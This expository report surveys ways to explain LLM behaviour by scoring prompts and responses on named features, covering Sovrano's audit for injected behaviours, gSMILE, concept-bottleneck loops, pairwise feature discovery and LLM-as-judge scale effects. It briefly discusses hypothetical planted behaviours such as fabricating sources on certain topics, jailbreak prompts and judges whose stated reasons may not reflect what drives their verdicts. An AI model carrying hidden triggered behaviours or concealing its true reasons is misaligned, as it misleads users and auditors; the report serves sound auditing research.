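# Turning LLM prompts and responses into interpretable scores, and what is lost

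## Why explanation methods need scores instead of text

A large language model (LLM) takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of why such systems produce the outputs they do. Most XAI methods that describe a model's overall behaviour work on tables of numbers, but an LLM's inputs and outputs are text. One way around this is to score every prompt and response on a few named features, such as how controversial a topic is or how subjective an answer is, and then explain how the response scores depend on the prompt scores. The resulting explanation is easy to read, but it describes the scores, and how far it also explains the model depends on how much the scoring left out.

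Two topics from Sovrano's *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) show this on a small scale. Sovrano asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to rate topics from 1 to 5 on properties such as positivity and negativity, and separately to explain each topic. A sentiment classifier then gave each explanation a polarity from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Topic | Positivity of the topic | Negativity of the topic | Polarity of the response |
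|---|---|---|---|
| Child Marriage | 1/5 | 4/5 | −0.776 |
| Zumba | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0.486 |

The negative topic got a negative response and the positive topic got a positive one. But the response about child marriage also listed limited education, a higher risk of domestic violence and poor health, and it called the practice a violation of human rights. A reader can't recover any of that from −0.776. Someone who has only the row cannot tell whether the model gave medical, legal or moral reasons, or whether its claims were true. The topic's own scores also leave out detail. A famine or a house fire might well get the same 1/5 and 4/5 as child marriage, and the Zumba row would probably fit gardening too. If the model wrote as it did because child marriage is a crime in many countries, no column records that.

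### Black-box and global explanation

A *black-box* explanation uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) contrasts this with white-box methods, which require access to the model's internal structure. Outsiders have little choice but to use black-box methods for many LLMs, because they can reach these models only through an interface that returns text.

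An explanation is *global* if it covers the model's behaviour over a whole set of inputs, and *local* if it covers a single one. For example, "Why did the model write this about Zumba?" is a local question, while "How does the tone of its responses depend on the topic?" is global. Auditors usually care about global questions, because a slant matters more when it affects thousands of answers. The *audited model* is the LLM whose behaviour the auditor wants to explain.

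Feature attribution methods give each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. Rule extraction methods produce if-then rules that imitate the model, such as "if the topic is uncommon and positive, the response is long". Sovrano points out that both generally require input features that one can vary and outputs that have an order.

The simplest form of attribution shows where these requirements come from. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, write it as

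φ(a) = h(X) − h(X without a)

where X is the full set of features, a is one of them, and h is the output as a number. For a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, this is straightforward. The analyst replaces the applicant's income with an average value, leaves the other columns alone, and subtracts one predicted probability from the other. For an LLM both halves of the operation are awkward. It is not obvious what removing a feature from a prompt means, and nobody can subtract one paragraph from another.

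The standard way to handle text outputs is to turn each response into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) calls the functions that do this scalarizers. If the model reveals its probabilities, the number can be how likely the original response remains after a change to the prompt. If the model returns only text, it can be how similar the new response is to the original. So even methods that never mention scoring put a score on the response. But similarity is a poor score for a global explanation, because it measures whether a response changed, not in what way, and only relative to one particular response. A similarity of 0.6 to the original answer about Zumba has no bearing on the answer about child marriage, whereas polarity puts both answers on the same scale.

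### Why words make poor features

Words seem like the obvious input features. Nobody has to choose them, and an analyst can delete any of them and run the model again. Most of these methods actually work on tokens, the words or fragments of words that an LLM processes.

A prompt of n tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, so a prompt of 20 tokens has 1,048,576, and testing each one takes another call to the model. Horovicz and Goldshmidt therefore test only a sample. Deleting one token at a time would take only 20 calls, but Naudot and colleagues give a small example where this method assigns too much credit. Suppose the output score is 1 when features a and b are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2 for an effect of size 1. Averaging over all the combinations would give each a half. Words in a phrase plausibly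 behave like this quite often. In "Explain Child Marriage", neither "child" nor "marriage" names the topic without the other.

The same prompt shows a worse problem, which more computing power would not solve. Deleting "child" turns the prompt into a question about marriage in general, and deleting "marriage" leaves "Explain Child", which is barely a request. To learn how the model responds to negativity, one would need an edit that makes the topic somewhat less negative and changes nothing else, and neither deletion does that.

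Researchers have tried gentler edits than deleting words. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) notes that deletion often breaks the grammar and makes the model's output erratic, and criticizes token-level methods for often giving weight to words such as "the" and "is". Its method considers only content words, and can replace a word with a neutral substitute or an antonym instead of deleting it. The paper concedes that neutrality is hard to define. An antonym can also change the topic, as when a prompt about child marriage becomes one about "adult marriage", which is an ordinary subject. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids picking a substitute by letting the position hold any token in the vocabulary, but it needs the model's probabilities for each next token, which an interface that returns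 only text does not supply.

How well does word-level explanation work in practice? One recent case is gSMILE, which Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, tried on versions of GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, all since superseded. The method has four steps:

1. Make many edited copies of a prompt by deleting or replacing tokens.
2. Run the model on each copy and measure how far the response has moved from the original one, using a distance that treats words with related meanings as close together.
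3. Fit a linear model that predicts this movement from which tokens changed, with more weight on copies that stay close to the original prompt.
4. Read off the coefficients as the importance of each token.

For "What is the meaning of life?", the important words were "meaning" and "life", as one would expect. With 32 edited copies, the linear model accounted for about 70% of the variation in how much each LLM's responses moved, but with 64 or more it accounted for only 15% to 48%. The 70% figure may be partly inflated by fitting a six-word prompt to so few data points, although correcting for that only lowers the GPT-3.5 value from 71% to 64%. The prediction errors mostly shrank as the number of copies grew, so the larger samples did not make the fit worse in every respect.

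Dehghani and colleagues tested words as features more directly, by checking whether the important words were stable. They added one token, which should have made no difference, to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the important words before and after. The overlap (shared words divided by all the words in either set) averaged 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude. The likely reason is one they list among the method's limitations. A linear fit relies on small edits having small effects, but small edits to tokens can change a response out of proportion to any change in meaning.

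Word-level methods can still help someone repair a single prompt by showing which word to change. Amara and colleagues edited the words that their method had picked out in jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and cut the attacks' success rate from 0.463 to 0.242. It is harder to build a global explanation from these results. "Zumba" matters a great deal in the prompt about Zumba and appears in almost no other, so pooling the results for a few thousand topics mostly produces a list of the topics. Some methods do combine local explanations into global ones. Sovrano mentions one for text classifiers, GELPE, whose features are whether particular words occur. That suits a classifier whose categories depend on vocabulary. For open-ended responses to thousands of different topics, it helps to have features that every topic has to some degree, such as positivity.

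### The procedure in symbols

In Sovrano's notation the whole procedure is short:

1. Take a topic τ and turn it into a prompt x. The simplest prompt is "Explain τ".
2. Run the audited model f to get the response y = f(x).
3. Score the topic on d features, which gives the *input scores* u.
4. Score the response on m features, which gives the *output scores* v.
5. Set the text aside and fit an explanation to the pairs (u, v), one pair for each topic.

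Sovrano used eleven input features and seven output features. The topic Child Marriage became eleven numbers, including 0.2 for positivity and 0.8 for negativity (the ratings divided by five), paired with seven numbers for the response. The table for GPT-3.5 Turbo had 4,179 topics. This report calls the mapping from a text to its scores the *abstraction*, and anything that assigns a score a *scorer*. A scorer can be a formula, a trained classifier, an LLM or a person.

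The input scores u here describe only the prompt's topic. This loses little information when every prompt has the same form. But real users add instructions that u doesn't capture, such as "explain this to a ten-year-old" or "in one sentence, please", and these affect the response. An *omitted feature* is a property of the text that affects the response but has no score.

Fitting the explanation to (u, v) avoids the problems of deleting words. Positivity is a column, and a method can compare 0.2 with 0.8 in that column just as it compares incomes. But the model f accepts text, not scores, and no prompt corresponds to the scores of Child Marriage with positivity raised to 0.8, so nobody can test what f would write in that case. Sovrano instead looks for a real topic with nearly the required scores and uses its output scores, which are already in the table, so the method needs no further calls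 to the model. This compares two different topics, which may differ in many ways that the eleven features do not cover.

This works only if topics with equal input scores get similar output scores. Sovrano acknowledges that this assumption can fail, because neither the model's responses nor the scoring is perfectly stable. As a safeguard, he collects many topics and checks that input and output scores are statistically related across them. This is a sensible minimum, since a relation across thousands of topics shows that the scores carry some information about the behaviour, but not how much they miss.

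### Surrogate fidelity and abstraction fidelity

The explanation fitted in the last step is often a *surrogate*, a simple model, such as a set of rules, that imitates the audited model's behaviour. *Surrogate fidelity* is how well it reproduces the output scores from the input scores. If g is the surrogate and v is a single output score, a common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(v − g(u))² / Σ(v − v̄)²

where the sums run over all the topics and v̄ is the average of v. A value of 1 means that the surrogate gets every row right, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing the average each time. Dehghani and colleagues use a weighted version of the same measure, and the percentages for gSMILE above are values of it.

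*Abstraction fidelity* is how much the scores preserve of the behaviour and what drives it. R² does not measure this, because it is calculated from the scores alone, without the text.

Either the scores or the surrogate can be inadequate when the other is fine. Suppose a model writes convoluted prose when a topic scores 1, 3 or 5 for how many fields it spans, and plain prose when it scores 2 or 4. Sovrano planted a behaviour of this kind as a test. The input score is enough to predict the style, but if the five values are equally common, the best straight line through the data is flat and its R² is 0. A more flexible surrogate would fix this without any change to the scores.

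Suppose that a model writes with polarity −0.8 about any topic that names a crime and with polarity 0.5 about everything else. Suppose also that every topic in the table that names a crime happens to have a positivity of 0.4 or less, and every other topic has a positivity of 0.6 or more. The rule "if positivity is below 0.5, the polarity is −0.8, otherwise it is 0.5" reproduces every row, and R² is 1. But the rule is wrong about the model, which does not respond to positivity at all. For the topic "Laws that ended child marriage", with a positivity of 0.8, the rule predicts 0.5 but the model produces −0.8. If the table had contained a few such topics, the fit would have dropped, which would have warned the auditor. Without them, adding ten thousand more topics like those already in the table would only make the wrong rule look better supported.

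On the output side, there may be no sign that the scores have lost information. Suppose two models' responses to Child Marriage both have a polarity of −0.776, but one response cites real harms and the other invents statistics. If the models' other output scores also match, any surrogate will be equally accurate for both. An auditor looking for misinformation would want to tell these models apart, but no surrogate fitted to this table can do that. The auditor would have to return to the responses and score them for accuracy.

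## Choosing which features to score

Auditors can score a feature such as accuracy only if they think of it or have a way to discover that it matters. They can choose a fixed set of features in advance, have an LLM propose features and revise them where predictions fail, or collect the reasons LLMs give when comparing pairs of texts.

### Lists fixed in advance

Sovrano started from three behaviours that can spread misinformation. *Valence framing* means presenting a subject selectively in a good or bad light. *Information overload* means giving the reader text that is too long or too complex, and *oversimplification* means treating a complex issue superficially. He suspected that a model's default beliefs about a topic triggered these behaviours. For example, a model that treats quantum theory as hard might give an explanation that is too long or too short.

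His eleven input features therefore describe how people usually see a topic. They fall into four rough groups:

- **Difficulty:** conceptual density (layered or abstract ideas), technical complication (specialist terms or procedures) and interdisciplinarity (how many fields the topic spans).
- **Familiarity:** commonality.
- **Agreement and stability:** social controversy, unambiguity, geographic variability and time variability.
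- **Valence:** positivity, negativity and neutrality.

The seven output features follow from the three behaviours.

| Output feature | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Length in characters | Overload if high, oversimplification if low |
| Gunning–Fog index (difficulty of the prose) | Overload if high |
| Sentiment polarity | Valence framing |
| Subjectivity | Valence framing |
| Three ratings by an LLM, one for each behaviour | The behaviour itself |

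The advantage of a fixed list is that every column measures something chosen in advance. Sovrano could compare five LLMs on the same columns. Because he did not tune the list to the responses, a relation between two columns is also less likely to be an artifact of searching through hundreds of candidates.

However, a fixed list covers only what its author already suspects, which Sovrano lists as a limitation of the method. The list may also cover some suspicions better than others. The LLM's ratings of framing correlated at 0.80 with the subjectivity score, but its ratings of oversimplification correlated at no more than 0.36 with any of the four simpler scores. The low correlation with length is unsurprising, because a short answer about a simple subject isn't oversimplified.

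The list of features also affected which topics went into the table. Sovrano had each LLM generate topics for every level of every feature, such as topics with a controversy of 4 out of 5. He used extra descriptors to broaden coverage, but the topics may still vary little in a property nobody listed. An auditor who later adds a feature may have to collect new topics as well as add a column.

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular problem could use an existing list of features, such as the ADeLe scales, which rate the level of various abilities that a task requires. But such a list is still fixed in advance, and somebody chose it for another purpose.

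### Lists refined where predictions fail

Another approach is to let the data show what is missing. The Text Bottleneck Models of Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, are an early example. They classify a text using only its scores on features that an LLM, in this case GPT-4, has proposed. The list starts empty and grows in a loop:

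1. Score the training texts on the current features and fit a linear model that predicts each text's label from its scores.
2. Find texts that have similar scores but that the linear model predicts badly.
3. Show these texts and the current list to the LLM and ask for a new feature that tells them apart. A second prompt repairs faults such as an ambiguous definition.
4. Score the texts on the new feature and refit the model. Keep the feature only if predictions on a sample of training texts improve by more than a set threshold.

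Ludan and colleagues ran the loop 30 times for each dataset. They illustrate it with two restaurant reviews. Both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one complains about the short menu and gives three stars, while the other likes the choice of dishes and gives five. If the list contains only "Food Quality" and "Atmosphere", both reviews score +1 on each. Two different texts with the same scores are a *collision*. The linear model has to predict the same rating for both reviews. Adding "Menu Variety" to the list gives them different scores, so the model can predict different ratings.

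In an audit, an output score would replace the star rating. For the imaginary model that writes negatively about any topic that names a crime, "Laws that ended child marriage" and "Laws that lowered bus fares" might have the same input scores but get responses with very different polarities. An LLM shown both cases might well propose "names a crime" as a feature.

Using a short list of features, Text Bottleneck Models nearly matched a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the same task on three sentiment datasets, averaging 89.6% accuracy against 90.0%. They fell further behind on six datasets of other kinds, averaging 74.5% against 82.3%. The gap was largest for detecting fake news, at 75.5% against 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the features of fake news depend on one another, since whether a claim is true can depend on when someone made it, and a linear model that adds up separate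 scores can't easily represent this.

Three of the researchers also checked the proposed features by hand. Only 1% were irrelevant to the task, but 25% repeated an earlier feature and 15% were leaky, meaning that the feature performs the whole task by itself. Leakage would be a serious problem in an audit, because an input feature such as "topics that the model describes negatively" would predict polarity very well without explaining it.

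The loop also requires many LLM calls, because the LLM has to score every text on every feature. Ludan and colleagues used only about 250 training texts per dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) calculates that scoring 560,000 texts on 476 features one at a time would take 266,560,000 calls. Sun and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT for features once per category, without refinement, and scored the texts with a similarity measure that takes much less computation. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary classifiers, but used between 208 and 476 features per dataset, and few auditors could make sense of an explanation with 476 features.

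*ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) keeps a one-pass list short by asking an LLM for 20 questions about each of 1,000 hospital admission notes, grouping the 20,000 proposals and keeping the top 50. A model that read only the answers predicted deaths in intensive care slightly less well than one that read the whole notes. With Llama models, the best AUC (the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived) was 0.860 for the answers and 0.889 for the whole notes. The answers are free text, so an auditor would still have to turn them into ordered scores. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) kept the step-by-step additions and instead cut the cost by using a small language model and no LLM annotations.

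A more recent version of the loop replaces features as well as adding them. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no features and score each text on them. After each round, the LLM received the classifier's errors, how often each feature occurred in each category, and how much accuracy fell when that feature was removed. It then kept the useful features and proposed replacements for the rest. When the task was recognizing emotions, it dropped the feature for exclamation marks, which occur with several emotions, and added one for a concrete threat, which points to anger.

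| Task | First list | Evolved list | LLM classifying directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

Average accuracy rose from 60.9% to 63.8%, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. Each figure is an average over three test sets of 100 texts. For emotions and credit risk, the first list's accuracy varied by about six points between test sets, so the gain of 3.7 points for credit risk could easily be chance. For news topics, the first list was already adequate and the later rounds did not help.

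Butler and colleagues also instructed the LLM to find only features that one can check directly in the text, such as a word or a name, and not to include any that require subjective judgement. This rule makes the scores easier to verify, but it would exclude controversy and most of the other features on Sovrano's list.

This kind of loop learns only from failures. If a wrong rule happens to fit every topic in the table, as the rule about positivity did in the crime example, there are no errors to show the LLM. If two responses differ by chance, an LLM will probably still find some difference between the two topics to explain it, and only a test on new topics would expose the mistake.

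### Lists drawn from pairwise comparisons

An auditor can ask an LLM how two texts differ instead of waiting for errors. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses an LLM to compare many pairs of texts. For each pair, the LLM describes in its own words which features distinguish the texts and identifies which text has more of each. A second LLM groups different wordings of the same feature. A statistical model then estimates a score for every text on every feature.

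Suppose that the first text in a pair exceeds the second by Δ on some feature. The model assumes that

P(the judge cites the feature) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(the judge picks the first text, if it cites the feature) = σ(Δ + β)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The term log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the gap, whichever text is ahead. The number γ is how readily the judge mentions this feature, and β is its preference for whichever text comes first. With γ = −2 and β = 0, the judge would mention the feature for 21% of pairs with no gap and for 73% of pairs with a gap of 3, and in the latter case it would pick the right text 95% of the time. Silence is therefore informative too, as it suggests that the gap is small. The fitting procedure looks for the scores, γ and β that make the judge's actual answers most probable, with a small penalty on large scores.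 A final filter removes features whose scores are too uncertain.

Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on 200 synthetic cover letters for a job as a security engineer, in which they had planted 16 relevant properties, such as years of experience and the prestige of the applicant's school. The pairwise method found features that tracked all 16. The direct method, in which GPT-5.4 read all the letters at once and proposed a list of features, tracked 13. Each method produced 21 features, of which 16 from the pairwise method and 13 from the direct method each tracked a single planted property. The pairwise method cost $3.45 and the direct method $0.26. Spending the extra money on repeated scoring left the direct method at 13, so its problem was in finding the features.

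Most of the benefit seems to come from the comparisons rather than the statistics. When several LLM calls scored the features the comparisons had found, they also tracked all 16, at nearly twice the cost. The statistical model mainly made the features easier to tell apart. The test was also favourable because the researchers made the planted properties nearly independent. In real job applications, experience and past employers are probably correlated, and a judge could easily merge them.

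On real text, the advantage was smaller. Arnaudo and colleagues used their features to predict which of two replies had changed someone's mind on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. The 16 most reliable features, with an LLM scoring each exchange separately, were 62.1% accurate. A list that GPT-5.4 proposed without seeing any debates was 61.3% accurate, and reply length alone was 59.3% accurate. The margins of error were more than three points, so the test hardly distinguishes the two lists.

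The same approach can audit an LLM's own decisions. Here the judge first says which of two essays is better overall and then names the qualities on which the winner is ahead. The statistical model assumes that

P(the first essay wins) = σ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K + β)

so each verdict is a sum of gaps on K named features. A feature on which the essays' scores are widely spread counts for more in the verdicts. Arnaudo and colleagues tried this on two sets of 100 student essays with four LLM judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The judges agreed more about which features mattered than about how much. On persuasive essays, the weight of a clear thesis was between 0.94 and 1.01 for all four, but the weight of sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11.

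These are the judges' stated reasons, which may not be what drives their verdicts. On comparisons left out of the fit, the fitted gaps predicted which features a judge would cite somewhat better than the judge's average habits did, with 3% to 23% less squared error. This shows that reasons and verdicts are consistent, but a judge could still respond to something it never mentions. The prompt also tells judges not to cite length in itself, although Arnaudo and colleagues note that LLM judges are known to favour longer texts. If one of the four judges did favour them, length could not appear among its features, and the effect of length would probably be attributed to something like "development of ideas".

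The methods work best together for auditing open-ended responses. An auditor could use comparisons or failed predictions to find candidate features on one set of topics, then freeze the list and fit the explanation on another set. This keeps the main advantage of a fixed list without requiring the auditor to think of every feature in advance.

### Scoring the topic or the prompt

An auditor also has to decide what the input features describe. Sovrano scores the topic, and the scoring prompt asks how text on the web usually discusses it. The following three prompts all have the same topic, so they would receive the same eleven scores:

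- "Explain child marriage."
- "Why do some people still defend child marriage?"
- "My cousin is 15 and her parents have found her a husband. What can she do?"

The second has slanted wording, and the third comes from a worried person who needs practical help. A good model should answer the three very differently. But if their input scores are the same, no function of those scores can predict different responses, and the surrogate would treat the variation as noise. The same problem arises when the scores omit earlier turns in the conversation. Worse, omitting a feature can cause bias. If people tend to ask about medical topics in an anxious tone and tone isn't scored, its effect may look like an effect of the topic.

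Scoring the topic is usually enough when every prompt has the same form. It also saves work because the same scores can be reused for every version of the model being tested. Someone auditing real conversations would need to score the prompt itself, for example on how emotional it is, whether it presupposes an answer and what kind of help it requests. The topic's features can be kept alongside these.

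### Features that overlap

Positivity, negativity and neutrality are three columns about nearly the same thing. Suppose that negativity n always equals 1 − p, where p is positivity, and that the polarity of the response is 2p − 1. Then all three of these formulas give the same predictions:

polarity = 2p − 1

polarity = p − n

polarity = 1 − 2n

The first gives all the credit to positivity, the second divides it equally, and the third gives it all to negativity. We can't tell which is right by collecting more data of this kind. We need topics where positivity and negativity don't add up to 1, such as one that people both praise and condemn. Real scores do depart slightly from that sum. Child Marriage scores 0.2 for positivity and 0.8 for negativity, which add up to 1, but Zumba scores 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2.

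Overlap also makes rules harder to read. One rule that Sovrano extracted from Llama 3.1 8B links higher subjectivity to topics that are dense, uncommon, very negative and not very neutral. If nearly all very negative topics also score low on neutrality, the last condition may add nothing. SHAP, an attribution method, assumes that features are independent, so Sovrano groups correlated features and gives each group joint credit. The result can show that valence matters, but not which of the three valence features is responsible.

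Merging the three into one scale from negative to positive would remove the overlap, but a topic that provokes both strong praise and strong condemnation would score near the middle, as would one that nobody has feelings about. It might be better to keep two columns, p − n for the direction of feeling and p + n for its strength. These hold the same information as p and n, and will often be less correlated.

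LLM-proposed lists have this problem too, especially if the LLM sees no data. In the ChangeMyView study, GPT-5.4 proposed 16 features without seeing any data, and they varied like only about four independent features. The 16 reliable features from pairwise comparisons varied like six to eight independent features, depending on how the LLM scored them.

### Testing a list before using it

A simple way to test a list of features is to look for a behaviour it can't express. The tester writes the behaviour as "when the prompt has A, the response does B", then writes two prompts that differ only in whether they have A, and two responses that differ only in whether they do B, and scores all four. If either pair gets identical scores, no rule based on these features can describe the behaviour.

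Sovrano's features are not enough to detect a behaviour such as "when the topic concerns Peru, the response cites sources that don't exist". The geographic variability feature measures how much a topic changes from one region to another, not which region it is about, so "Maternity leave in Peru" and "Maternity leave in Chile" could easily get the same eleven scores. On the output side, a real reference and an invented one can have the same length, difficulty, polarity and subjectivity, and none of the three LLM ratings measures whether a source exists. To detect this behaviour, the auditor would need one new column for the country, another for the share of cited sources that are real, and enough topics about Peru to compare with the others.

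## Turning prompts and responses into numbers

Once the list of features is final, every topic and response needs a number for each feature. The auditor has to decide what assigns the numbers, on what scale and with what prompt, and how to combine the parts of a long text. Any of these decisions can change the scores for the same text.

### Choosing a scorer

Sovrano used formulas for length and the Gunning–Fog index, two classifiers for sentiment and subjectivity, and LLMs for all the other scores.

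A formula is the easiest scorer to inspect. The Gunning–Fog index is

Fog = 0.4 × (words ÷ sentences + 100 × complex words ÷ words)

where a complex word is, roughly, one with three or more syllables. Take a text of 100 words in 5 sentences, with 15 complex words. It has 20 words per sentence and 15% of its words are complex, so its index is 0.4 × (20 + 15) = 14. This roughly corresponds to the years of schooling a reader needs. If the writer cuts every sentence in half, the index falls to 0.4 × (10 + 15) = 10.

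The same text always gets the same index, and anyone can check the calculation. But the formula counts "family" as a complex word and "flux" as a simple one, and shuffling the words within each sentence doesn't change the result. Layout can also affect the index, because a program that finds sentences by looking for full stops might treat a list of ten bullet points as one long sentence.

A classifier can respond to meaning, but its scores are easy to misread. Sovrano's polarity is the classifier's confidence in the dominant sentiment, with a minus sign if that sentiment is negative. So the −0.776 for Child Marriage reflects how confident the classifier was that the response was negative, not how negative it was. A mildly critical text with a clearly negative tone could get a more extreme score than a harshly critical one full of jokes.

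An LLM can rate almost any property that an auditor can describe in a prompt, including ones like oversimplification that have no obvious formula. Sovrano had each audited model rate the topics to get its own beliefs about them. If Llama rates a topic as obscure and GPT-4o doesn't, Llama's rating is presumably the one that helps explain Llama's answers. But the two models' ratings may not be comparable. A commonality of 4/5 from one model could correspond to 3/5 from the other, so their rules could differ even if the models answered every topic alike.

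People can also assign the scores, but at this scale it would take a lot of work. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten people rated the sentiment of each sentence and fifteen rated the toxicity. Having ten people rate each of Sovrano's eleven features on each of the 4,179 topics for GPT-3.5 Turbo would take 459,690 ratings.

### How many levels

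Sovrano's ratings have five levels, which limits the distinctions a rule can make. Suppose a model changes its tone only for the most negative tenth of topics, but a fifth of all topics get 5/5 for negativity. Then no threshold on this score can separate that tenth from the rest. A finer scale might, if the scorer can distinguish between them.

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested how much the scale itself affects LLM ratings. Five LLMs rated the same texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 different scales. The scales had a range of 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed either whole numbers only or any number, and were either centred on zero or not. To compare the ratings, Jo and colleagues converted each rating r to

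z = (r − a) / (b − a)

where a and b are the ends of the scale, so that z always runs from 0 to 1. They then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect. On average, the score of a text moved by about 0.1, and about a fifth of the texts moved between the low, middle and high thirds of the scale.

Rounding could explain most of the change in scores on the three-level scale, but much less of it on the 21-level scale. With whole-number ratings on the three-level scale, z can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the underlying scores were evenly spread, rounding them to the nearest level would move them by 0.125 on average. Switching between whole numbers and any number moved the scores by 0.146. On the 21-level scale, rounding would move them by only 0.0125, but the switch moved them by 0.078. Some of the rest may be ordinary variation between runs, since the models did not run at temperature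 0, the setting that removes random choice. But the scale probably also changed the ratings themselves.

The effect depended on the property. Between 8% and 10% of texts changed category for sentiment, 13% to 15% for political leaning and 29% to 40% for toxicity. A scale centred on zero suits toxicity poorly because toxicity runs from absent to severe and has no opposite. The LLMs seemed to use 0 for "not toxic" on these scales. On a scale from −5 to 5, 0 becomes a z of 0.5, so harmless comments look moderately toxic. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar problem with ten LLMs. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models rated toxicity 0.31 points higher than people did, after conversion to a scale from 1 to 7.

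Jo and colleagues therefore recommend scales without negative numbers for properties of this kind. Sovrano's topic ratings use such scales, with positivity rated from 1 ("not positive") to 5 ("very positive") and negativity rated on its own scale.

The evidence for finer scales is less clear. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that ratings from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 differed from the average human rating by 0.44 points per sentence, compared with 0.55 for scales with seven whole-number levels. But one of the two seven-level scales was the troublesome one from −3 to 3. The comparison also favours finer scales because the average of ten people's ratings can be 4.5, which a whole-number rating can't match. Even a perfect scorer would be wrong by about 0.25 points on average if it had to round to a whole number from 1 to 7. The finer scales may only have let the LLMs report the same judgement more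 precisely.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, using six LLMs and twelve graduate students. Agreement between the average LLM rating and the average human rating was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100, where 1 would mean identical scores. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study compared ranges of numbers rather than numbers of levels, although it is sometimes read as support for having few levels. The best range was 0 to 100 for judging whether sentences mean the same thing and 0 to 10 for judging the quality of chat answers, but with only 25 items for each task, these differences could easily be chance.

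None of these studies shows that five levels are too few or too many for an audit. Jo and colleagues suggest repeating the main analysis on at least one other scale. An auditor would do this by scoring the topics again, say from 0 to 10, and checking whether the rules stay the same.

### Describing the levels

Sovrano's prompt labels only the two ends of the scale and leaves 2, 3 and 4 as bare numbers, which may be enough. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B rate responses from 1 to 5, using written criteria that described what to assess and defined each level. Without the criteria, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.666 to 0.591 for GPT-4o and from 0.641 to 0.555 for Llama. But describing only levels 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. Those descriptions were written by hand for each task,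 though, and are much more informative than a label like "not positive".

More detail in the prompt seems to help mainly when the scale is confusing. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried a minimal prompt, a longer one with three examples, and a third that also described the levels, set out a reasoning procedure and gave more examples. From the shortest prompt to the longest, agreement with people on toxicity rose from 0.910 to 0.941 (1 is perfect). Most of this gain came from fixing problems with the −3 to 3 scale. For sentiment, agreement stayed at about 0.96 with all three prompts.

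Jo and colleagues instead used a longer prompt that broke each property into parts and had the LLM rate every part before giving an overall score. This made almost no difference to how far scores moved when the scale changed. A list of parts shows the LLM what to look for in a text, but not how much of it deserves a 3 or a 4. A description of each level could specify that.

### Writing the scoring prompt

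Sovrano prompts the model separately for each feature, asking it to evaluate, for example, "the conceptual density of the texts in the whole web about" a topic. The prompt includes a sentence explaining what the feature means, but no examples. The model gives a score from 1 to 5, followed by a very short explanation. With one prompt per feature for each topic, scoring the 4,179 topics takes 45,969 calls to the model.

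Web text about a topic can be more positive or negative than the topic itself. Malaria is a deadly disease, but most web pages about mosquito nets are probably hopeful, so "Mosquito Nets for Malaria" could reasonably get a high score for positivity. The model estimates this score from its training, without searching the web. That suits Sovrano's purpose, but an auditor who wanted to know how people write about mosquito nets would have to collect the pages and score them.

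The order of the output also matters. An LLM writes its answer from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the score can't influence it. When Yamauchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o neither criteria nor a reference answer, putting the reasoning first raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487, but it made almost no difference when they gave it both (0.664 to 0.666). Sovrano's prompt defines the feature but barely describes the levels, so putting the reasoning first might improve the scores a little, though it would make the outputs longer.

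### From probabilities to one rating

Before an LLM writes a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Temperature* controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks at random, choosing more probable tokens more often. Sovrano scored everything at temperature 0, which gives the most likely rating.

Suppose that the probabilities are 0.40 for a rating of 3, 0.35 for 4 and 0.25 for 5. The most likely rating is 3, although the model gives a 60% chance to something higher. The *expected rating* weights each level by its probability:

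0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.85

Another topic with a probability of 0.98 on 3 would also get a 3 at temperature 0, so the two topics would look identical in the table. The most likely rating can also change by a whole point after a small change in the prompt's wording. If the new wording swaps the probabilities of 3 and 4, the most likely rating rises from 3 to 4, but the expected rating rises only from 3.85 to 3.90.

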